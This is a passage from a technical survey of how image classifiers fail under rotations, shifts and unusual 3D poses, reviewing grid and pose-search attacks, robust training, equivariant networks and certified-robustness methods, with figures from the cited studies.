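Despite using 200 steps and full access to the model, the gradient attack found fewer errors than ten random guesses on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than a single random guess, which is odd because the attack starts from a random setting and is meant to improve on it. For pixel perturbations, gradient attacks find more errors than random guessing, as in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues described above.

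Engstrom and colleagues explain the reversal by plotting the loss against the angle and the shift for individual images. The surface has many peaks, most of them low. A search that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, where the loss may be a little higher than at the start but the model still labels the image correctly. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a model don't form one continuous range. It might misclassify a picture at 10 degrees, get it right at 14 and fail again at 20.

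The loss has peaks in pixel space too, but earlier work had found that nearly all the peaks a gradient attack reaches are high enough to fool the model, so which one it reaches matters little. A search over rotations and shifts can vary only three numbers, which leaves it few ways around a low peak.

A gradient attack is therefore a poor way for a defender to test robustness to rotation. It lowers the standard ImageNet model's accuracy by 13 points, but the model can lose 45.

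### Training on random and on worst transformations

The best-known defence at the time, training the model on pixel perturbations computed to fool it, did not carry over to rotations and shifts. Under grid search, the defended MNIST model's accuracy was 1.2%, far below the undefended model's 26%. On CIFAR-10 the defended model scored 6%, against 3% for the standard model, but its accuracy on unchanged images was 12 points lower. When the researchers combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the drops in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that robustness to one kind of attack has little to do with robustness to the other.

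Engstrom and colleagues tested data augmentation by applying a new random rotation and shift to every training image at every step, drawn from the same range that the attacker could use. They compared this with robust training, in which they sampled ten transformations of each image and trained only on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
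|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On ImageNet, random augmentation raised accuracy by 5 points on randomly transformed images but by only 1.5 points under grid search. Worst-of-10 training raised grid-search accuracy by 21 points. With random augmentation, widening the rotation range to 40 degrees hardly changed grid-search accuracy (33.9%).

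The two methods minimise different things. Write $t$ for a setting of the angle and shifts. Augmentation minimises the average loss over settings, and robust training approximately minimises the highest:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(T(x;t)),y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\max_{t}\,L(f(T(x;t)),y).$$

Suppose that 2% of the rotation and shift settings fool the model on every image. The model then scores 98% on random transformations and 0% under an exhaustive search. Random augmentation draws one of the bad settings for a given image only about once in 50 passes through the data, so these settings, like rare poses, have little influence on training. If training instead samples ten settings for each image and uses only the one with the highest loss, it uses a bad setting 18% of the time.

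However, the ImageNet comparison slightly understates how much augmentation steadied the model's answers. The augmented model lost 10 percentage points of accuracy on unchanged photographs, while the robust model did not, and it did better on randomly transformed images than on upright ones. Perhaps upright, unshifted photographs had become rare in its training. Under grid search, the augmented model kept half of its accuracy on unchanged photographs, while the standard model kept 41% of its own and the robust model 69%.

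Robust training takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because the model must evaluate ten copies of each image before learning from one. Using the full grid would multiply the time by hundreds.

A defence that takes less computation is to have the model vote: it classifies several copies of the incoming image, each turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the label that most copies receive. The attacker then has to find a rotation and shift where most of the nearby angles fail too. Voting raised the standard ImageNet model's accuracy under grid search from 31% to 40%, and that of the model with worst-of-10 training from 53% to 56%. Combined with robust training over the wider range of angles, voting brought this accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST. But it only works if the model handles slightly turned images well. Voting cut the standard CIFAR-10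 model's accuracy on unchanged images from 93% to 80%, and it made grid search more successful against the standard MNIST model.

The defences also depended partly on how the corners of the transformed images were filled. A CIFAR-10 model trained on randomly transformed images with black corners scored 60% under grid search when the attacker's images also had black corners, but 41% when mirrored pieces of the picture filled them. Training on a mixture of both gave 57% and 53% respectively. Tilting a real camera produces neither kind of corner, because more of the scene comes into view. Engstrom and colleagues did not test that case.

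### Penalising a changed answer

Robust training asks for the right label on the worst copy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also asked the model to give the same answer to the transformed copy as to the original. One version of their objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\,L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)\Big],$$

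where $x'$ ranges over the transformed copies of $x$, $D$ measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They prove that if the model is flexible enough, the best solution of the first term alone already gives the same answer to every copy. Real training stops short of the best solution, and the penalty pushes the model towards it.

On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under grid search from 71% to 77%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 90% to 93%. In both cases the penalty removed more than a fifth of the remaining errors with little extra computation. It helped even more with plain random augmentation, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58% to over 73%, which is better than worst-of-10 training without the penalty and takes a fraction of the time. Training with the penalty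 also matched or beat several networks with symmetry built into their architecture. Sampling 20 transformations instead of 10 tripled the training time and improved accuracy very little.

Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using grid accuracy on the test images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, although they report that a wide range of values beat training without the penalty. To check that 775 settings are enough, they also tried a finer grid of 7,500 in some experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly.

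According to their theory, with unlimited data, the classifier that is best against the worst transformation is also best on ordinary images, provided that no transformation changes the correct label. Rotating a 6 by 30 degrees meets this condition, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. On real data, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 95.5% with standard training to 96.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 90.4%. SVHN accuracy may have improved because house numbers already appear at various tilts.

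It is less clear how well the method works with more kinds of transformation. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) repeated part of the work on MNIST in a small project with a different network. Grid search was again the strongest attack. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the standard model but only to 87% for a model with worst-of-10 training. The project then let the attacker stretch and skew the digits as well, which raised the number of parameters to six. A grid with five values for each of the three new parameters would have had almost 97,000 settings, so the test used random samples. A model trained on the worst of ten such transformations scored 76% against the worst of ten and 40% against the worst of a hundred. Testing with ten samples therefore made the model look almost twice as robust as testing with a hundred did, and even a hundred may overstate its robustness.

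### Newer networks

No published study appears to have repeated the full grid of rotations and shifts on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest tests use either shifts alone or rotations that were not chosen to fool the model.

Shifts chosen by an attacker also change a classifier's label more often than random shifts do, though the gap is smaller in the strongest models. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the frame slightly within a larger photograph, as a small turn of the camera would, so that one edge of the scene disappeared and a little more came in at the other. At the largest shift size tested, nine pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, a random shift changed ResNet-50's label on 8% of images, and an attacker who picked the shift could change it on 30%. For DINOv2, a much larger network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, the figures were 4% and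 16%. Scale alone did not guarantee robustness, since Open-CLIP, which trained on some two billion captioned pictures, did worse than ResNet-50, at 9% and 35%.

Their remedy, which needs no retraining, uses a fixed formula to score every possible crop of the incoming image and gives the network only the highest-scoring one. A shifted photograph contains almost all the same crops as the original, so the same crop usually scores highest, whether or not it is a good view of the object. For DINOv2, this cut the attacker's success rate from 16% to 11% at nine pixels and from 7% to 1% at one pixel, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points.

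Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, ran a grid search, again over shifts alone. They tested XCiT-Small, a transformer design from 2021, on all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels, and pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. A redesigned version that processes shifted images consistently fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but took seven times as long to train. Another redesign, described in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), made networks much steadier under shifts but brought no significant improvement under rotation.

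Most of the evidence on rotation concerns quarter-turns. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well DINOv2 divides photographs into labelled regions, using a small add-on trained to turn the network's output into labels. The score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, fell from 0.76 to 0.46 when the photographs were on their side, even though the test turned the network's output upright again before scoring it. Shifting the photographs with wrap-around left the score at 0.76. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features that several image encoders, including DINOv2, produce for a handwritten character and its rotated copy. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and became less similar beyond that. The small angles in the 2017 experiments may therefore now be the easier part of the problem, but similar features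 do not guarantee the same label, especially when an attacker picks the angle.

Qiu and colleagues also asked general-purpose models that take both images and text whether one picture could be a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% for photographs of familiar things turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The figures fell to 85% and 73% for simple sketches of the same kinds of object, and to 70% and 55% for handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees. The researchers attribute the decline partly to unfamiliarity, which would fit the pattern of failures on rare inputs. Their results only partly support this, since both models were less accurate on handwritten English letters than on the mixture of 50 scripts, many of them obscure. Identifying a rotated copy is also harder than recognising an object, and the models did better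 when asked only whether two pictures showed the same object.

In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 photographs turned on their side and asked how the objects in them relate to each other. All three models lost accuracy on every set of questions, but by widely varying amounts. On the R-Bench benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 80% to 79% and Gemini from 76% to 49%. On MMRel, GPT-5.1 fell from 90% to 59% and Claude from 64% to 30%. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so Claude's 30% suggests a systematic error. The model may have answered according to the rotated picture. After a quarter-turn, a cup that was on top of a table appears beside it, but Shin and colleagues counted only the original answer as correct.

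Telling GPT-5.1 that the picture had been rotated barely helped. *RotBench* (2025) may help explain this, as it found that leading models of this kind struggle to tell one angle of rotation from another. Turning the picture upright first worked much better. A small separate network identified the orientation correctly more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the corrected images was within about half a point of its accuracy on the originals. But the network only had to handle quarter-turns. An attacker could choose an angle in between, or look for images whose orientation the network gets wrong.

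## Built-in symmetry and proofs of robustness to rotation

Robust training makes errors at odd angles rarer without ruling any of them out. For a few angles, a designer can get an exact guarantee by building the symmetry into the model. Take any classifier $f$ that returns a score for each class, turn the incoming image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and average the scores:

$$F(x)=\tfrac14\big[f(x)+f(Rx)+f(R^2x)+f(R^3x)\big],$$

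where $R$ is a quarter-turn. Turning $x$ by 90 degrees only changes the order of the four terms, so $F$ gives the same answer in all four positions. This property is called invariance. Here it is exact, because a quarter-turn of a square image moves every pixel to another place on the same grid, and it holds however badly $f$ was trained.

Averaging a classifier's scores over an image's four 90-degree rotations doesn't guarantee the same label at 45 degrees. For an image turned by 45 degrees, the average uses different copies, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so the averaged classifier $F$ may label it differently. Averaging also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. Suppose a detector flags anything that scores above 0.5, and it gives a pistol 0.9 when upright and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other positions. The average is 0.4, so the averaged detector misses the pistol in all four positions,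 including the upright one that the original detector caught.

### Symmetry in every layer

An ordinary convolutional network slides small filters over the image, each of which responds to a pattern such as an edge. If the image shifts, the map of responses shifts with it, apart from effects at the borders. This is equivariance, which Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write as

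$$\Phi(T_g x)=T'_g\,\Phi(x).$$

$\Phi$ is a layer or a whole network, $T_g$ transforms its input, and $T'_g$ makes a matching change to its output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary filters are not equivariant to rotation, since a filter for vertical edges stops responding when the edge is rotated to horizontal.

Cohen and Welling's layers apply every filter in four orientations and keep all four response maps. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn rotates each map and moves the four maps one place along in a cycle. Later layers can therefore detect parts in a particular arrangement, such as a barrel at right angles to a grip, in any of the four orientations of the whole object. The network takes the highest response over the four orientations only at the end, which makes the label invariant to quarter-turns.

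On 50,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits, this network had an error rate of 2.28%, against 5.03% for an ordinary network with about as many parameters. A version that took the highest response after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%, probably because it discarded the orientation of the parts relative to each other. This test measures average error over random rotations, not error at the worst angle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports, citing earlier work, that rotation-equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. But Yang and colleagues' training penalty did at least as well as several such networks, so it isn't clear that building in equivariance works better than good training.

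### Turning the input upright first

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts each image into a standard orientation first. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) generate many transformed copies of the input, use large pretrained models to score how typical each one looks, and pass on the most typical. They report significant gains under both two- and three-dimensional rotations for CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and SAM, which outlines objects.

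If the copies are quarter-turns, the same four are always available, so the result is exactly invariant, apart from ties. With finer angles or rotations in depth, the result is only approximately invariant. The typicality score comes from trained models, so an attacker can target it too, by looking for an input that makes the system choose a bad view.

### What the symmetry costs

A model that ignores half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. This matters little for a weapon detector, because a knife is still a knife when it is upside down, but it could matter more for a filter that has to read text in uploaded pictures.

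Rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees blends pixels, which breaks the symmetry slightly. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS* that rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a different picture from rotating it by 30 degrees once, so even a perfectly symmetric network would receive different inputs in the two cases.

The more serious limitation in security work is that rotating a flat picture does not show the other sides of an object. A pistol pointed straight at the camera appears as little more than a muzzle, and rotating the picture does not recover the gun's outline. Some networks are equivariant to three-dimensional rotations, and *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) sets out the mathematics behind several. These networks suit data that record an object's three-dimensional shape, such as a cloud of points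 measured on its surface. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a rotation-invariant network for such point clouds kept its accuracy when the objects turned but lost much of it when the researchers added noise or hid part of the object.

### Proof by bounding every pixel

A grid search can find failures, but it can prove there are none only if the grid contains every possibility. A grid can include every whole-pixel shift in a range, so an image that survives all 169 shifts in Michaeli and Soudry's test is safe against those 169. Angles are continuous, so a model can still fail at angles between those tested. A certificate is a proof that a given model's answer on a given image cannot change anywhere within a stated range of transformations, including the points between grid settings.

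In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG that finds certificates by bounding each pixel's brightness at every angle in the range. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle $\varphi$ runs from 0 to $\pi/4$ radians (45 degrees):

1. Sample a few angles and compute the pixel's brightness at each. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it was 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
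2. Find the straight line that stays at or below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. Here it was $1.07-0.90\varphi$.
3. Limit how far the true brightness could fall below the line between the samples. If the gap between them changes by at most $L$ per radian, then within an interval of width $w$ it is never smaller than its value at the midpoint minus $Lw/2$. The program keeps splitting the interval with the worst limit until the answer is accurate to a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, it found a shortfall of 0.08.
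4. Lower the line by both amounts. The result, $0.97-0.90\varphi$, lies below the pixel's brightness at *every* angle in the range. Find an upper line in the same way.
5. Repeat this for all the pixels and give the lines to a verifier, a program that calculates, layer by layer, limits on the score each class can reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no angle in the range can change the label.

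The lines matter because they record how each pixel varies with the angle. An earlier method gave each pixel only a minimum and a maximum, which allows many images that no rotation could produce, such as one with every pixel at its darkest. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, that method certified 28.4% of the images that the network classified correctly when upright, while DeepG certified 87.8%.

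DeepG can fail to certify an image even when no attack exists, because its bounds also include some images that no rotation produces. On an MNIST network trained on randomly shifted digits, 100 random shifts of up to two pixels fooled the model on 4% of images, while DeepG certified 46.5%. Whether an attack exists for the remaining images, about half, is unknown. Proofs also become harder when transformations are combined. DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but only 34% for rotations of up to 5 degrees combined with small changes in size, contrast and brightness, even though random attacks found no failures for this combination.

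Computing time limited DeepG to small tests. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Certifying an MNIST digit over 30 degrees either way took 0.4 seconds instead of 211, and certifying a CIFAR-10 image over 10 degrees took under 8 seconds instead of about 40 minutes. The added speed makes it more practical to divide the range of angles into smaller pieces, which tightens the bounds. With pieces of one degree instead of six, the certified share of MNIST digits rose from 86% to 98%, which was every digit the network classified correctly.

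### Proof by voting

Li and colleagues certify a classifier that votes over randomly altered copies of the input, much like Engstrom and colleagues' voting defence. For shifts with mirrored edges, a random shift on top of the attacker's shift is just another shift, so the attacker can only move the centre of the random distribution. If the vote was won by a wide enough margin, a small move cannot change the result.

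Rotation doesn't combine so neatly, because of the blending of pixels. Li and colleagues therefore vote over random *pixel noise*, at many closely spaced angles. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and that at a given angle the leading label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the vote and the runner-up at most $p_B$. Then the vote gives the same label to any image within a distance

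$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is about 0.64. A separate calculation bounds how far the image at *any* angle in the range can be from the nearest sampled one. If that distance is less than $R$ throughout and the same label wins at every sampled angle, no angle in the range can change the answer.

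The vote shares are estimated from up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, so the guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% allowance for error. It applies only to the voting classifier, so the system in use has to classify many copies of every input. The method also paints everything outside a central circle black to avoid the problem of filling the corners.

The table gives the share of test images that the model both classified correctly and provably kept correct over the whole range of angles.

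| Dataset | Rotation, either way | Method | Images tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30° | Pixel bounds, Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 98% |
| MNIST | 50° | Voting, Li and colleagues | 500 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Pixel bounds, Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Voting, Li and colleagues | 500 | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° | Voting, Li and colleagues | 500 | 63.6% |
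| TinyImageNet | 5° | Pixel bounds, Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 18% |
| ImageNet | 30° | Voting, Li and colleagues | 500 | 30.4% |

The networks and training differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. The drop from digits to photographs is much larger. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is hard for these networks even without rotation. One network, which other researchers had trained specifically for certification, classified only 26% of upright images correctly, and Cohen and colleagues certified 13% of all test images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

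On CIFAR-10, the voting classifier was also much harder to fool in practice. Under the strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, it kept 69.4% accuracy, compared with 21.4% for an undefended model. On ImageNet the accuracies were 37.8% and 37.0%, so the method added a proof but almost no robustness. The worst-of-10 training described above offers no proof, but it reached 53% on ImageNet with a different network, under a grid search that also included shifts. A defender may well prefer it for its higher measured accuracy.

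### Rotation against pixel perturbations

Defending a model against rotation can make it less robust to pixel perturbations. In *Can We Have It All?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained equivariant networks on progressively larger rotations and shifts. The networks became more robust to those transformations but steadily less robust to pixel perturbations. Training on progressively larger pixel perturbations likewise steadily reduced robustness to rotations and shifts. A curriculum that gradually made both kinds of change harder improved both kinds of robustness, so the trade-off depends at least partly on how the model is trained.

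Other experiments agree only in part. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, training on pixel perturbations lowered grid-search accuracy on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Balunović and colleagues found that adding pixel perturbations to random shifts in training raised the share of MNIST digits that DeepG could certify against shifts of up to two pixels from 46.5% to 77%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. They suggest this is because the slack in DeepG's bounds affects the network like noise in the pixels. They did not report whether the combined training reduced robustness to pixel attacks.

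How much the trade-off matters depends on what the attacker can change. A smuggler controls how a pistol lies in a bag but would find it hard to set individual pixels in the scanner's image, so giving up some pixel robustness for rotation robustness may be reasonable at a checkpoint. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture to a website can both rotate it and alter its pixels.

### Outside the certified range

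A certified accuracy of 65% at 10 degrees means that an attacker who receives a random image from that test set and may only rotate it by up to 10 degrees succeeds at most 35% of the time. The proof does not cover an 11-degree rotation, a bent or half-hidden object, or different lighting, unless the certified range includes them. Li and colleagues certified some combinations of changes. On ImageNet, adding brightness changes of up to 20% and a very small pixel perturbation to the 30-degree rotations reduced the certified share from 30.4% to 26.6%.

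Each certificate also covers only one image, and the percentages apply to images drawn from $P$, not to images the attacker chooses. The defender could compute a new certificate for each input, but without the true label, this proves only that the model's answer is stable. If the model confidently mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer, the image may be certified as "hairdryer" at every angle in the range.

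None of the certificates above covers a change of viewpoint, because they all calculate pixels from a single flat image. A proof of robustness to an object tipping towards the camera would need a model of the object's three-dimensional shape.

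## Experiments with three-dimensional objects in unusual poses

A renderer, the kind of program used in video games, takes a three-dimensional model of an object and calculates the picture a camera would record from a chosen position under chosen lights. It can therefore show the object's other sides, which rotating a flat picture can't do. A researcher can change only the object's pose and keep its colours, the lighting and the background the same. If the classifier's label then changes, the pose must be the cause.

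### Searching over pose

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a renderer to search for poses in which image classifiers fail. Their models describe an object's surface as thousands of small triangles. To put the object into a new pose, the program moves every corner $v$ of every triangle to

$$v'=R_{\text{yaw}}\,R_{\text{pitch}}\,R_{\text{roll}}\,v+t.$$

For an upright object facing the camera, yaw turns it like a plate on a turntable, pitch tips it towards or away from the camera, and roll turns it clockwise or anticlockwise in the picture. The vector $t$ moves the object sideways, up or down, and nearer or farther.

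As with flat images, the attacker looks for the setting that gives the model the highest loss. Here each setting consists of six numbers, three angles and three distances, which is too many for a full grid search. Covering every orientation of one object in steps of 5 degrees would take about 187,000 pictures, even if the object stayed in one place. Alcorn and colleagues therefore relied mostly on random search. They drew each angle from the full circle and placed the object at random, with its centre always inside the frame.

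The experiments used the best 30 of about 100 purchased three-dimensional models. Twenty were vehicles and the other ten were roadside objects, such as a traffic light and a park bench. Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled 83% of pictures correctly when the objects stood upright at three ordinary distances. In random poses, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time.

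That figure mixes several effects. Many random poses put the object far from the camera, and the network got most of its correct answers at close range, so the object's size in the picture accounts for some of the errors. A second test separates the effects better. The researchers took 100 poses of each object that the network had labelled correctly and replaced one of the six numbers that define the pose with a random value. A new pitch caused an error 83% of the time, a new roll 81% and a new yaw 69%. A new distance caused an error 81% of the time and a sideways move 42%. The smallest turns that changed the label were typically 8 to 10 degrees. The starting poses were also randomly sampled, so some of them may already have been unusual.

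Lighting made little difference to accuracy, which varied by 2.3 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes for the median object. The network's confidence was also lower when it was wrong, typically 0.21 against 0.41 when it was right. A system that abstains at low confidence would therefore catch many of these errors, but not all, because errors with a confidence of 0.7 or more occurred across the whole range of poses.

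An attacker may want a particular wrong label. Alcorn and colleagues tried to steer each object towards its 50 most common wrong labels, and random search reached the target in 78% of attempts. Another method reached it in 92% by nudging each number that described the pose up and down, then changing the pose to raise the target's score. Engstrom and colleagues found that a gradient attack on flat images did worse than ten random guesses, but the two results may not conflict. The pose search began at the best of 300 random poses, so it probably started near a high peak in the target's score. Each of its steps also took 18 pictures, so a comparison at equal numbers of steps somewhat favours it. The method needed only the network's scores, so a black-box attacker could use it.

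### Using the same poses against other networks

An attacker who can't query the real system can search for poses that fool a network of his own and hope that they fool the real system too. To test this, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet, an older network, mislabelled a median of 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 mislabelled a median of 99.4%.

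These nearly perfect transfer figures are misleading, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of *random* poses of the same objects. The attacker would have done about as well against it without searching. The networks also usually gave different wrong labels. AlexNet gave the same label as Inception-v3 in only 10% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 28% of its own.

A test on YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, is more informative because it has a comparison group. The test used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognises well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, compared with 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. Poses that are hard for one network therefore tend to be hard for another, though YOLOv3's failure rate varied widely between objects. Among the poses that had fooled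 Inception-v3, YOLOv3 missed the school bus in nearly all of them but still found the jeans in 70%, where "person" counted as a correct label.

Poses that cause misclassification also occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and posed their 3D models to match. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renderings. The experiment doesn't measure how common such poses are, because the researchers started with photographs that the network had mislabelled.

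### Retraining on the bad poses

Adding misclassified poses to the training data proved an effective defence only for the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories that were not in the training data, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

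The retrained network had learned to recognise one fire engine from every side, but this helped very little with a different fire engine. One example per category may be too few for a network to learn anything more general. Still, a defender who renders one model of a pistol in every pose and trains a detector on the pictures should not assume that it will recognise other pistols.

### Errors where no pose is rare

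Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations for the failures. The training images may lack some views because photographers favour others, or the networks may be fragile even near views that the training images cover well. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by removing the gaps in the training images.

They rendered 40 models in each of 11 categories, with 1,000 images per model, for a training set of about half a million images. They sampled the camera's direction uniformly from a whole sphere around the object and allowed any camera tilt, including upside down, so no viewpoint was rarer than any other. The test images came from the same distribution, so $P$ and $Q$ were identical in camera and lighting.

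The search starts from an image that the network labelled correctly and draws a group of slightly different camera settings from a bell-shaped distribution. It renders an image from each setting and ranks the settings by the network's confidence in the correct label. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings with the lowest confidence and draws a new group. It repeats this until the network mislabels an image or 15 rounds have passed, and it uses only camera settings within the range covered in training.

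For 71% of the images that ResNet18 labelled correctly, the search found a nearby error by changing the camera, with an average change of only 1.83% of its range. Changing the lights instead succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.5%. The table shows how the result varied with network design.

| Network | Correct before the search (%) | Of those, fooled by a small camera change (%) |
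|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76 | 58 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 |
| Shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 58 | 85 |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 63 | 85 |

Each figure in the last column is an average over ten repeats of 20 images each, so small differences mean little. Together, the two columns imply that ResNet18 labels about 22% of images correctly and keeps the correct label throughout the search, compared with about 45% for the anti-aliased network. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy were also harder to fool, but none was a strong classifier, so this result may not hold for better ones. The images were also hard to classify because they showed plain grey objects under up to four coloured lights, and some may have been difficult for people.

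This result suggests that rarity doesn't explain every failure. The errors were spread across the range of camera positions with no clear pattern, so the networks had no obvious weak area that more balanced data would have fixed. An attacker could often fool such a network by slightly adjusting an ordinary pose, without needing a rare one.

But the experiment doesn't rule out a broader version of the same explanation. Ten numbers describe the camera in these scenes. Combining two values of each in every possible way would take 1,024 images, more than the training set had for any one object, and the lights add at least 11 more numbers. A uniform distribution covers all these settings evenly but very sparsely, so every view is new to the network even though no view is less likely than another.

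Madan and colleagues' experiments on artificial data support this interpretation. They trained networks to separate two groups of points, one with all its coordinates between −10 and 10 and the other with all of them between 20 and 40. Any single coordinate is enough to tell the groups apart. The networks were over 99% accurate, but the search still found an error near practically every point until the training set passed a certain size. Increasing the number of coordinates from 20 to 100 multiplied that size by roughly 100, and with 500 coordinates ten million examples were not enough. The researchers attribute the errors to most points lying close to the boundary between the classes when there are many dimensions. Plots of the errors on the artificial data fit this explanation, but the researchers could not draw such plots for the rendered images, so the cause of those errors is less certain.

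They also added 20,000 of the errors they had found to 100,000 training points with 100 coordinates each, and the search still found errors every time. They did not report the same test on images.

### Larger networks and larger training sets

By 2022, researchers had trained networks on hundreds of millions of images, and Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, measured how much this had helped. They rendered 17 objects against several backgrounds, rotated each one about a single axis at a time, and tested 38 networks. Accuracy was between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points lower, averaging 29.5, when objects were more than 10 degrees from upright than when they were within 10 degrees.

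These losses are much smaller than those in Alcorn and colleagues' random search, probably mostly because the tests differed. The 38 networks included older designs from the ResNet family, and even the worst of them lost fewer than 46 points. Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about one axis and kept their size fixed, whereas the earlier study changed everything at once. When they rotated the objects about all three axes, every network lost a further 6 to 16.5 points. When they also varied the size, the total loss ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points, and the best network's accuracy was only 75%.

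Most of these combined results were close to the product of the network's accuracy on rotated objects and its accuracy on resized ones. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time under each change alone would be right about 64% of the time under both. An attacker can therefore get a high error rate by combining an odd angle with an unusual distance, even if neither causes many errors alone.

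The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images, but the amount of data alone did not explain its lead. A smaller network trained in the same way on the same images did no better than many trained on far fewer. SWAG did worse than EfficientNet-L2 despite being trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Abbas and Deny point out that EfficientNet-L2's training included rotated copies of the images and SWAG's did not. These copies made EfficientNet-L2 very robust when the whole picture was rotated, but it still made errors when the object tipped towards or away from the camera.

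All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture. At that angle, EfficientNet-L2 confused a tank with a shield. Turning an object 90 degrees away from its usual view is therefore a simple rule that an attacker can follow without access to the model.

Losses were smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny used frames from videos that workers had filmed while walking around everyday objects, and accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. However, someone walking around a chair films it upright from every side and rarely from below, so the videos contained few of the poses an attacker might choose.

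### People and networks on the same pictures

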